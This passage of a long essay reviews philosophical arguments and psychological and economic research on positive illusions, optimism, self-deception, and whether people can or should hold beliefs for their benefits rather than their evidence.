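James's climber benefits from his confidence because James wrote the example that way. Whether hopeful beliefs benefit real people is an empirical question. Even philosophers who count a belief's benefits as reasons to hold it can count only the benefits it actually brings.

### Positive illusions

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that mentally healthy people tend to have three illusions. They think too well of themselves, expect a better future than the odds support, and overestimate their control over events. An example of the illusion of control is that people feel more in control of a dice roll if they throw the dice themselves. For much of the twentieth century, most theories of mental health had instead described a healthy person as someone who sees herself and the world accurately.

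Taylor and Brown thought these illusions made people happier, kinder and more persistent. Part of their case was that mildly depressed people and those with low self-esteem seemed to judge themselves more even-handedly. They admitted that the evidence linking illusions to good moods was "largely correlational rather than causal". One exception was an experiment by MacFarland and Ross, who led some people to credit themselves if they succeeded at a task and blame the task if they failed. These people were in a better mood after succeeding, and in a less bad mood after failing, than people led to the opposite explanations. So a flattering explanation can improve someone's mood, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

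Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the benefit "remains unproven". They also doubted that some of the illusions were illusions. Taylor and Brown had argued that most people can't be better than average, so many who think they are must be wrong. But if nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, nine of the ten are better than the average of one accident each. Most people can't be better than the *median* driver, but a survey in which most say they are doesn't show which of them are mistaken. Colvin and Block added that students at elite universities may be right to think they are better than most people, and that people often rate themselves by the standards that suit them.

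Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that students also rate themselves above other students at their own university. They thought choosing a flattering standard was one way to keep up an illusion. They accepted that some studies had found depressed people to be too gloomy rather than accurate, but said this didn't matter because healthy people were still too positive. This reply supports the claim that illusions are common better than the claim that they are good for people, because it no longer contrasts healthy people with those who see clearly and suffer for it.

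They also stressed that they were defending mild distortions, in areas where people have some control. A patient who thinks she can cure an advancing disease may cope badly, while one who slightly overestimates her control over the symptoms may cope well. In a study they cited of men tested for HIV, those with the virus were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS than those without it, so they were probably too optimistic. The more optimistic infected men also took better care of their health. But taking care of his health gives a man more reason to be optimistic, so the good habits may have caused the optimism. Block and Colvin (1994) answered that the two sides' interpretations "cannot be reconciled" and asked readers to judge for themselves.

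### How strong the link is

*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 299 samples with 126,916 people. Self-enhancement means having an unrealistically positive view of oneself.

| Outcome | Link with self-enhancement |
|---|---|
| Wellbeing, as people rate their own | 0.18 |
| Wellbeing, as others rate it | 0.12 |
| Later wellbeing, allowing for earlier wellbeing | 0.14 |
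| How favourably strangers rate them | 0.11 |
| How favourably people who have met them rate them | −0.04 |

The correlation of 0.18 between self-enhancement and wellbeing accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in wellbeing between people. Self-enhancers make a good first impression, which seems to disappear once people know them, though the correlation among acquaintances is too close to zero to show that they dislike self-enhancers. People who exaggerated their competence and drive also came across as less warm and honest.

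Some earlier studies found that self-enhancers were badly adjusted. Dufner and colleagues trace some of these results to a fault in the method. Suppose Rosa and Mia each rate their own leadership at 7 out of 10. Rosa's friends like her, so they rate her leadership at 8 and describe her as happy. Mia's friends don't much like her, so they rate hers at 5 and describe her as unhappy. If researchers measure self-enhancement by subtracting the friends' rating from the woman's own, Rosa scores −1 and Mia scores 2. Mia then counts as an unhappy self-enhancer, although both women gave themselves the same rating.

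The positive results have a similar weakness. Someone who exaggerates her abilities may also exaggerate her happiness, and most studies asked people to rate both. The psychology blog Replication Index argues that this alone could explain the correlation. It also objects that many studies using outside raters measured illusions with questionnaires that partly capture real personality differences. It describes a study of 458 families in which a student and both parents each rated one another's wellbeing. Positive illusions predicted people's ratings of their own wellbeing, but were not significantly linked to the wellbeing on which all three raters agreed. Dufner and colleagues' figure of 0.12 for outside ratings suggests some real link, though probably a small one.

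### Favourable views and false views

Even a solid correlation between optimism and wellbeing would not show that *false* optimism helps. Happiness may cause the optimism, since putting people in a good mood makes them think they are more likely to succeed. Or good circumstances may cause both. A woman with a secure job and good health has reason to be happy now and to expect a good future. Controlling for earlier wellbeing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If she has just heard that she will probably be promoted, her optimism will rise today and her wellbeing will rise when the promotion comes. Sedikides (2022) notes in *Self-enhancement and physical health* that the link between self-enhancement and psychological health is partly heritable, so the same genes may contribute to both.

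The benefit of a false view of oneself is also hard to separate from that of a favourable one. Suppose two women rate their intelligence at 7 out of 10 and are equally happy, but on tests the first scores 7 and the second scores 4. The second woman's mistake hasn't made her happier than the first, who is right. But she may be happier than a third woman who scores 4 and knows it. A study that compares people of equal ability will then find that self-enhancers are happier, even if all that matters is thinking well of oneself. Orth and Robins (2022) estimate that self-esteem, which may be entirely deserved, has effects averaging 0.10 on various life outcomes after similar controls.

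This distinction may be little comfort to the third woman, who can't think highly of her intelligence without being wrong. But she could think well of herself for something else, such as her patience or her skill as a gardener. So a need for self-respect supports any particular false belief less than it first seems to.

### What optimism does for performance

To test whether optimism causes success, researchers have to create the optimism. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) created it by giving people false feedback after a practice test. In one experiment, they told a random half of the test-takers that they would probably get 70 per cent of the answers right on the real test, and told the other half 30 per cent. Other participants, who knew about the feedback, predicted how each group would do and could win prizes for accuracy.

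| Task | Optimistic group | Pessimistic group | Actual gap | Gap observers expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing people's ages | 42.7% right | 39.4% right | 3.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Maths problems | 45.3% right | 44.0% right | 1.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Finding Waldo in 12 crowded pictures | 5.57 found | 5.29 found | 0.28 | 2.06 |

None of the actual gaps was statistically significant. The feedback did change what people expected. In the maths experiment, the optimistic group expected to get 68 per cent right and the pessimistic group 47 per cent. Optimists also tried harder to find Waldo, a cartoon character hidden in each picture. They searched for 15.0 minutes on average, about a fifth longer than the pessimists' 12.4, for a gain of at most a few per cent.

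These experiments can't rule out a small benefit. With about 155 people in each group, the Waldo results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.3 pictures to a gain of 0.8, but not with the gain of two pictures that observers expected. Optimism may also do more for people who have months to practise than for people taking a short online test. Even so, these results suggest that effects as large as the climber's, whose confidence raised his chance from 0.3 to 0.7, are unusual.

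The observers' mistake may come from everyday experience, in which confident people tend to succeed, often because they have good reason to be confident. In a later experiment, observers also saw each person's age, practice score and other details. According to The Psychologist, they judged the importance of these details fairly accurately but still overrated optimism.

People recommend optimism only for some purposes. Tenney and colleagues asked what someone should believe if her true chance of success was, for example, 65 per cent. Participants recommended a figure about 8 points too high on average for a person who needed motivation to work hard, but something close to the truth for one who had important decisions to make. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995), in *Effects of mindset on positive illusions*, found that people already think more realistically when choosing a goal than when pursuing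 it. This division is sensible if people can keep to it, but many pursuits involve further decisions. The doctoral student working hard on her thesis also has to decide after each setback whether to go on.

### Expectations over many years

David de Meza and Chris Dawson looked at the longer term in *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (2021). They used a British survey that asked the same people each year whether they expected their finances to improve, and a year later asked what had happened. For 1,601 people followed over 18 years, they compared whether each person usually expected too much or too little with that person's life satisfaction and psychological distress. People with realistic expectations had higher wellbeing than those who habitually expected too much or too little.

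This study has an advantage over most research on positive illusions because it compares people's expectations with what later happened to them. But the study is observational. Someone who has a run of bad luck will look like an optimist in such data, because her finances keep falling short of reasonable expectations, and the bad luck could make her unhappy whatever she had expected. Following people for many years makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

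The same belief can be pleasant at first and harmful later. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, Burgh and Melo (2025) cite research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, who stayed optimistic by not taking a genetic test. This spared them some dread, but people who don't know whether they have the gene may plan badly for the years ahead.

### A small dose of optimism

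The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker argued in *Optimal Expectations* (2005) that a little false optimism is nearly always worth having. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good things and make the best decisions they can given their beliefs. Optimism makes the future more pleasant to think about but leads to worse decisions, and when the beliefs are only slightly too optimistic, the pleasure outweighs the harm.

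Anna can illustrate this. Her credence that she is pregnant should be 0.25, and she has a week to wait for another test. Suppose that looking forward to a baby is worth $100 to her if she is certain and proportionally less if she isn't, so each extra 0.01 of credence gives her a dollar's worth of pleasure. She also has to decide what share, s, of her plans for the year to rearrange. If she is pregnant she should rearrange them all, and if she isn't she should leave them alone. Suppose the cost of getting this wrong is $500 times the square of the gap between what she did and what she should have done. Her expected cost is then

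500 × [0.25 × (1 − s)² + 0.75 × s²] = 93.75 + 500 × (s − 0.25)²

Her best choice of s is 0.25. If her credence is too high, she will set s equal to that credence, and the last term is her resulting loss.

| Anna's credence | Extra pleasure | Extra cost of bad planning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.26 | $1 | $0.05 | $0.95 |
| 0.35 | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| 0.45 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
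| 0.55 | $30 | $45 | −$15 |

Economists call the gain first-order because it grows in proportion to the mistake, and the loss second-order because it grows with the square of the mistake. A small mistake causes very little loss because rearranging slightly too many plans is nearly as good as rearranging the right number. In this example, she does best with a credence that is 0.1 too high.

The result doesn't hold for every kind of decision. With $50,000 at stake, Hannah should leave the queue at her bank only if her credence that it will be open tomorrow is above 0.9996. If optimism raises her credence from 0.98 to 0.9997, she will go home and accept an expected loss of $1,000 to avoid a $20 nuisance. Her credence has moved by less than 0.02, but every alternative to her best option is much worse.

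Anna's calculation also leaves out disappointment. Tenney and colleagues note that optimistic people are more likely to be disappointed. If disappointment after the next test makes Anna feel as bad as the extra hope made her feel good, she gains nothing from the hope and still suffers the effects of bad planning. Whether a little optimism benefits people therefore depends on how they feel afterwards as well as while they wait.

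Other economists assume that distorting a belief is a mental burden in itself. Augias and Barreto (2022), in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, model a person who weighs this burden against the pleasure of anticipation. Their assumptions imply that, for any given course of action, a wish multiplies the odds given by Bayes' rule, as the wish factor does in Thaler's model. They cite an experiment by Coutts that supports their assumption of a mental burden over the assumption that distorted beliefs do harm only by leading to bad decisions.

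If only mental strain limits how far people distort their beliefs, nothing ensures that they stop at a point that is good for them. Augias and Barreto show that it is easier to persuade a wishful person to take a risk with a high possible payoff than to take a precaution. A broker can sell her a risky investment more easily than he could to a realist, but a health agency will have more trouble persuading her to pay for preventive treatment. In Burgh and Melo's version, an optimist ignores the worst outcomes of each option. Suppose she can have $50 for certain or an even chance of $90 or nothing. The gamble is worth $45 on average, but if she considers only the better half of its outcomes, she values it at $90 and takes it.

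### Deceiving oneself and convincing others

Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec tried to produce self-deception in the laboratory for their 2010 paper *Self-deception as self-signalling*. Participants sorted unfamiliar Korean characters into "male" and "female" according to how they looked. Later they sorted characters again, this time predicting each one's category before seeing it. They tended to say that a character matched their prediction, even when they would otherwise have put it in the other category. Participants could earn money for accuracy, and the amount of self-deception varied with the incentives.

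Saying that a prediction had come true didn't make it true, so the benefit was presumably a feeling of having been right. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec found that participants were most confident when they deceived themselves moderately, which suggests that people who always declare themselves right don't convince themselves. The benefit was also small and brief, since the predictions were about characters that meant nothing to the participants.

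A false belief may be more useful if it helps the believer convince somebody else. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others better. Rigoli uses this idea to explain unconscious belief. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested it in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), in two experiments with 688 people. After the participants took a difficult test, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. This half became more overconfident than the rest, even in estimates they gave privately.

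To test whether confidence is useful, Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave participants feedback that was partly random, so some people became more confident through luck rather than better performance. These people were more persuasive in the conversations that followed. This is better evidence of a benefit than the correlations with wellbeing, because chance determined who got the extra confidence. The result also fits Dufner and colleagues' finding that strangers see people who exaggerate their own competence as more capable.

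In this case the believer benefits by making other people worse off. If ten people apply for one job, an applicant who overrates herself may get the job instead of a better candidate, which also hurts the employer. If all ten overrate themselves equally, nobody gains an advantage, and the employer learns only that confidence is no guide to ability. Clifford's complaint that unsupported beliefs harm others is strongest in cases like this, where the believer gains because others are harmed.

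These benefits may also be short-lived, so overconfidence may help people more in a job interview than in the job itself. In research by Paulhus, described on Replication Index, 124 people met repeatedly in groups. At first, members rated self-enhancers as better adjusted than others (a correlation of 0.36), but at the later meeting the correlation was −0.11.

### Whether evolution favours false belief

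If motivated beliefs lose people money and friends, it may seem odd that evolution hasn't removed them. Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, is one possible explanation. It applies the reasoning behind the threshold F/(F + M) to natural selection. Suppose a forager sees a curved shape in the grass. Jumping away from a stick does her 1 unit of harm, and failing to jump away from a snake does her 99. She should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/100, even though near that threshold she will be wrong about 99 times out of 100. Evolution should therefore favour people who make many minor mistakes to avoid a few serious ones.

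Lynch's objection to error-cost theories applies here too, because the forager would be just as safe if she jumped without *believing* there was a snake.

The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler gave a more specific model in *The evolution of overconfidence* (2011). Two individuals can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each claims it if she thinks she is the stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the harm to each from a fight is 2. An individual with a 0.4 chance of being stronger would gain 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 on average from fighting, and all 10 if her rival didn't claim the prize. But she will claim it only if she is overconfident and puts her chance above 0.5, say at 0.6.

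Overconfidence stops helping when the prize is small compared with the losses from fighting. If the prize were worth only 3, she would lose 0.8 on average by fighting with a 0.4 chance of winning. Overconfidence also makes rivals worse off as a pair. Two overconfident rivals who fight over a prize of 10 have 6 left between them, whereas if one had backed down, the other would have kept all 10.

Individuals in the model follow a poor rule, "claim if you are probably stronger", and overconfidence makes up for it. Someone with accurate beliefs and a better rule, such as "claim if your chance of winning is above 0.2", would do just as well in the first contest and also know to back down in the second. So the model shows that evolution could favour bold *behaviour*, but false beliefs evolve in it only because creatures are assumed to have no other way to become bold.

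Motivated reasoning may also have survived without being useful. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an online essay, gives the example of someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening who persuades himself that going to bed half an hour late won't matter. He has nobody else to convince, and he will be tired tomorrow. The essay suggests that humans have an old mental system that seeks immediate pleasure and a newer one that plans ahead, and that the old system has learned to get what it seeks by supplying the newer one with excuses. On this account, motivated reasoning is a side effect of being able to plan. One commenter objects that this doesn't explain gamblers who overrate their next lottery ticket, unless the belief is itself pleasurable. The theory is speculative, but it shows why a habit being common is weak evidence that it is useful.

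Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009) whether evolution has ever favoured false beliefs for their own sake. They set the strict conditions that the false belief must have helped people regularly and not by luck, that it must be a real belief, which excludes the forager who jumps to be safe, and that it must have been useful itself rather than a by-product of a useful system. Of the candidates they considered, they thought only positive illusions qualified. Their argument relied heavily on the research that Taylor and Brown had started, which has since produced small correlations that could have several causes. Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments, published ten years later, provide firmer evidence that a false belief can benefit the person who holds it, but the benefit they found was in persuading strangers, not in better health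 or a happier life.

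## Whether people can knowingly believe for the benefit

Pragmatists would let the dying shipowner believe for comfort, but this is little use to him if he can't keep the belief while knowing why he holds it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can knowingly keep a belief for comfort, and psychologists have begun to ask people whether they do.

### Williams's argument

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that nobody can knowingly believe something at will. In outline:

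1. If a person could form beliefs at will, she could form them whether or not they were true, and she would know this.
2. To regard a thought as one of her beliefs, she has to regard it as showing how things are.
3. She can't regard a thought that way if she knows that she produced it without caring whether it was true.
4. So she can't knowingly form a belief at will.

Suppose the shipowner wills himself to believe that the hull was sound. If he then asks himself whether it was, he finds no support for the idea except his own decision, and he will probably conclude that he was only imagining it. Shah's transparency argument is about what can count as a reason for belief, whereas Williams's argument is about what is possible.

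Someone could escape the third step by forgetting. Jonathan Bennett imagined a community whose members can will themselves to believe things but always forget afterwards that they did so. Bennett still thought that belief was involuntary, but according to *Choosing and Refusing*, a paper that defends voluntary belief, he admitted that the case for this still rested on intuition.

The third step is also weaker when a person has some evidence. In an example from Carl Ginet, a man is fifty miles from home when his wife asks whether he locked the front door. He vaguely remembers locking it. Turning back would be a nuisance and worrying would spoil the trip, so he decides to believe he did. He still cares whether this is true, and has only decided that a vague memory is enough evidence. A critic could reply that he has decided to stop worrying and drive on, which is acceptance rather than belief.

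Other philosophers think belief at will makes sense but that human beings can't do it, just as they can't digest at will. William Alston reported that he couldn't believe the United States was still a British colony, even for $500 million. But the evidence against that claim is overwhelming, and James had in mind questions that the evidence leaves open.

### What people say about choosing beliefs

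In one experiment in *Choosing and Refusing*, 350 people read about Mrs. Platters, who works for a governor. He tells his staff that anyone who stays must believe that a certain bill will pass, and she chooses to believe it. In other versions, she has to want the bill to pass or be in one of eight other states of mind. People agreed most strongly that she could choose her state of mind when it was a belief, with an average rating of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.9 across all ten versions. In a second experiment, Mrs. Platters chose to believe that humans would soon discover intelligent aliens, because she had heard that people who believed this were happier. The average rating was 6.0.

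*Choosing and Refusing* argues that people would not agree so readily that someone can choose a belief if the idea made no sense. But participants in the first experiment were much less sure that Mrs. Platters now believed the bill would pass *because* she had chosen to. They were also quite willing to say she could choose to *know* it would pass, which suggests they were using these words loosely.

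Participants might also have answered differently about themselves. In four studies reported in *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, Cusimano and Goodwin found that people credited others with at least moderate control over many states of mind. In later work described by PsyPost (2020), they found that people think they have less control over their own beliefs than others have over theirs. When judging other people, participants tended to rely on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything." Cusimano thinks the feeling of having little control is probably closer to the truth, but that psychologists haven't settled the matter.

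### Indirect routes

Both sides accept that people can change their beliefs indirectly. Bennett thought one could make a man believe in UFOs for a while by isolating him for several days and then bombarding him with propaganda. Pascal's advice to go to Mass relies on habit and also puts the doubter in the company of believers. Attention matters too. Clifford's shipowner became confident by dwelling on his ship's safe voyages instead of its repairs.

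These methods usually work by changing what the evidence seems to be. After a year of sermons, Pascal's convert can probably give arguments for God's existence, and he needn't think that his faith rests on its benefits. Williams's argument doesn't rule this out, so permission to believe for the benefit can at least mean permission to use such methods. It is harder to say whether the convert could keep his faith if he came to think the arguments were poor.

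### The illusion of objectivity

Psychologists have long assumed, as Kunda did, that people can't knowingly believe something for the benefit of believing it. Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg called people's mistaken faith in their own impartiality an "illusion of objectivity". On this view, people who noticed that a wish had influenced them would correct for it, so a wish keeps shaping beliefs only if its influence goes unnoticed.

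A good deal of evidence supports this. People see wishful thinking in others more readily than in themselves, and even those who admit to past biases usually deny that they are biased now. In one survey, 78 per cent agreed with statements such as that they considered it important to be able to justify their beliefs with rational arguments and evidence. If the illusion is universal, people can use the freedom James offered them only by deceiving themselves.

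### What people recommend to others

In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) tested whether people want others to follow the evidence alone. In their first study, 839 people each read one of six stories. In one, campus police have found cocaine in John's room. John tells his childhood friend Adam that it isn't his and asks for his trust, but John has no roommate and people have seen him with drug dealers. Participants first estimated the probability that an impartial artificial intelligence with all the information in Adam's mind would assign to John's innocence, and then said what Adam ought to believe.

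| Hopeful belief | Best estimate from the evidence | What the person ought to believe |
|---|---|---|
| A newlywed's marriage will last | 49% | 68% |
| A woman's husband will survive cancer | 24% | 36% |
| A Black man approaching in the street isn't dangerous | 30% | 39% |
| A new pupil will behave well | 17% | 25% |
| A friend is innocent | 39% | 44% |
| A woman at a medical practice is a surgeon | 30% | 31% |

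Except in the last story, people recommended a higher credence than they thought the evidence supported. A moral benefit could have this effect by lowering the amount of evidence required, or by being a separate reason to believe. To distinguish the two, the researchers also asked for the highest and lowest estimates that would be consistent with the evidence. On average, the highest was 54 per cent for the person in the story and 50 per cent for the impartial machine, and the lowest was 19 per cent for both. So people thought the same information allowed the person to be slightly more hopeful than the machine, but not more pessimistic.

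About 17 per cent of participants recommended a credence above the range they had just said the evidence allowed. In the marriage story, a third did. These participants seem to have counted the benefit of a belief as a reason to hold it, apart from the evidence.

A second study, with 1,021 people, compared a close friend or relative of the person in question with a more distant acquaintance who had the same information. Participants were more likely to say that the friend or relative had sufficient evidence for the hopeful belief, and less likely to say so for the gloomy one. In the third study, 19-year-old Brian has just married and learns that 70 per cent of couples like him and his wife divorce within five years. Cusimano and Lombrozo analysed the answers of the 142 participants who thought that Brian and his friend Patrick had nearly the same evidence. These participants took that evidence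 to make divorce about 60 per cent likely, but still rated Brian as more justified in believing that there was *no* chance of divorce (5.2 out of 7) than that there was a 70 per cent chance (4.1). For Patrick, the two ratings were almost equal.

Brian's optimism might help his marriage last. Adam's trust can't change whether the cocaine was John's, yet people recommended extra hope in his case too, though they may have taken "ought to believe" to include how Adam should treat his friend. Cusimano told PsyPost that the studies show what people think is right, not how they reason, and that people might want others to be biased without wanting to be biased themselves.

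David Armor, Cade Massey and Aaron Sackett reported in 2008 that people often recommend optimism over accuracy, and that they recommend more of it than they expect others to have. Cusimano and Lombrozo found the same in some of their stories. For example, participants expected the newlywed to follow the evidence but thought he should be more hopeful, so they weren't just excusing a common weakness. Earlier research on recommended optimism, including that of Tenney and colleagues, had left open whether people thought the optimism was accurate. For instance, someone might expect a woman committed to a plan to have better reasons for confidence than one still deciding.

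### Beliefs that people admit lack evidence

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) then asked people about their own beliefs in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*. The 122 participants in one study and 225 in another said whether they believed claims such as that God exists, that people have free will and that genetically modified food is safe, and which way their evidence pointed. They also rated whether believing each claim would make them better friends or more useful to society, and whether it would make life easier or make other people like them more.

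People believed 90 per cent of the claims they thought their evidence favoured, and 17 per cent of the rest. But in the fifth of cases where they saw the most moral value in a belief, they held it 43 per cent of the time even when they said their evidence didn't favour it. They rated these beliefs as fairly well justified, at an average of 4.9 out of 7. Whether a belief would make their lives easier or make them more popular had no comparable effect.

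This is hard to reconcile with a universal illusion of objectivity, but it doesn't show that people believe *against* their evidence. The researchers counted evenly balanced evidence as not favouring a claim, so some of these people may have done what James recommended and settled an open question on the basis of need. Nor does it show that they chose their beliefs. A woman may have believed in God since childhood and only later noticed that her arguments can't explain all the good her faith does.

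Other experiments tested for both bias and awareness of it. In one, 700 people read about a real study of tipping in Houston restaurants. Some read about a study that had found that ethnic minorities left smaller tips than white customers, and the rest read about one that had found no difference. Only 53 per cent accepted the first result, compared with 70 per cent for the second, although participants' guesses beforehand had leaned slightly towards the first. Those who didn't accept the first result were more likely than those who did to say a concern for respect had influenced them. They also thought it had influenced other people no more than themselves. Overall, 60 per cent of participants said this concern had affected them as much as it should, as did 74 per cent in a similar experiment with 1,070 people.

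A further experiment, with 800 people, concerned the consequences of error. Participants read a result from a Dutch study of puberty blockers for adolescents with gender dysphoria. Some read that the patients' psychological functioning had improved, and others read that their dysphoria had not improved. People who worried most about treatment that patients might regret were slower to accept the first result and quicker to accept the second, even allowing for their prior beliefs. People who worried most about patients missing treatment they needed did the reverse. Both groups tended to cite these worries as influences, and about three quarters of participants said they had given each worry the right weight. Their reasoning resembles moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes of a belief can affect how much evidence it needs.

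People's reports of what influenced them are only a rough guide to what happened in their minds. In the tipping experiments, the researchers asked directly about respect, and even people who showed no sign of bias rated its influence near the middle of the scale. Some participants may have inferred afterward what must have influenced them, without noticing it at the time.

### Approving of bias and showing it

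Jettinghoff asked people directly what factual beliefs should be based on, and found three groups. "Empiricists" mostly approved of accuracy alone, "moralists" also approved of moral considerations, and "indiscriminates" approved of emotional and, to a lesser extent, social ones as well. In a sample of 1,249 people chosen to resemble the American population in sex, party and education, 20 per cent were empiricists, 49 per cent moralists and 31 per cent indiscriminates. The shares varied widely between samples, but empiricists were never a majority.

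To see whether people reason as they say they should, Jettinghoff gave 1,262 people a test of emotional or analytic intelligence, then falsely told each of them that they had scored 20 percentiles above or below what they had expected. A self-serving person told that she lacks a skill may decide it isn't very useful. Only the indiscriminates reacted like this. Among them, the gap between those who got good news and those who got bad news was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A preregistered replication with 1,264 people found a smaller gap, again only among the indiscriminates.

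These results suggest that people who show this bias don't have to hide it from themselves, because they see nothing wrong with it. But participants described their standards after taking the test, so the news may have affected their answers. The indiscriminates, who gave fairly high ratings to almost everything, may also include people who tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire.

Disapproving of bias doesn't always prevent it either. In Jettinghoff's last experiments, even empiricists were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence if it supported their side of a moral dispute. They may still have believed they were being objective.

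### Common standards and correct ones

The studies show that many Americans don't accept Clifford's rule. They think loyalty, respect or the good of others can justify a more hopeful belief than the evidence supports, and some apply this standard to themselves. They are less willing to accept private benefits as a justification. Participants who read Cusimano and Lombrozo's stories thought a wish to avoid being upset was a poorer excuse for optimism than a duty to a friend, so they might not have much sympathy for the dying shipowner.

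A common standard can still be mistaken. Most people who try the taxi puzzle, for example, wrongly ignore how few of the city's taxis are green. Cusimano and Lombrozo take no position on whether their participants were right. They say only that psychologists shouldn't try to correct morally motivated reasoning before establishing that it is an error.

Philosophers use common judgements as evidence when they ask whether Andrew wronged the wedding guest or what friends owe each other. But an evidentialist can accept much of what these participants said. If they meant that it would be good for Brian to be hopeful about his marriage, Kelly and Shah could agree.

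They also said that Brian had better evidence for a zero chance of divorce than for a 70 per cent chance, even though they had already judged that his evidence made divorce more likely than not. An evidentialist has to call that a mistake. So does Pace, who defends James but doesn't allow belief in anything less likely than its denial. Rinard could defend Brian's certainty because it might benefit him, but that benefit wouldn't improve his evidence.
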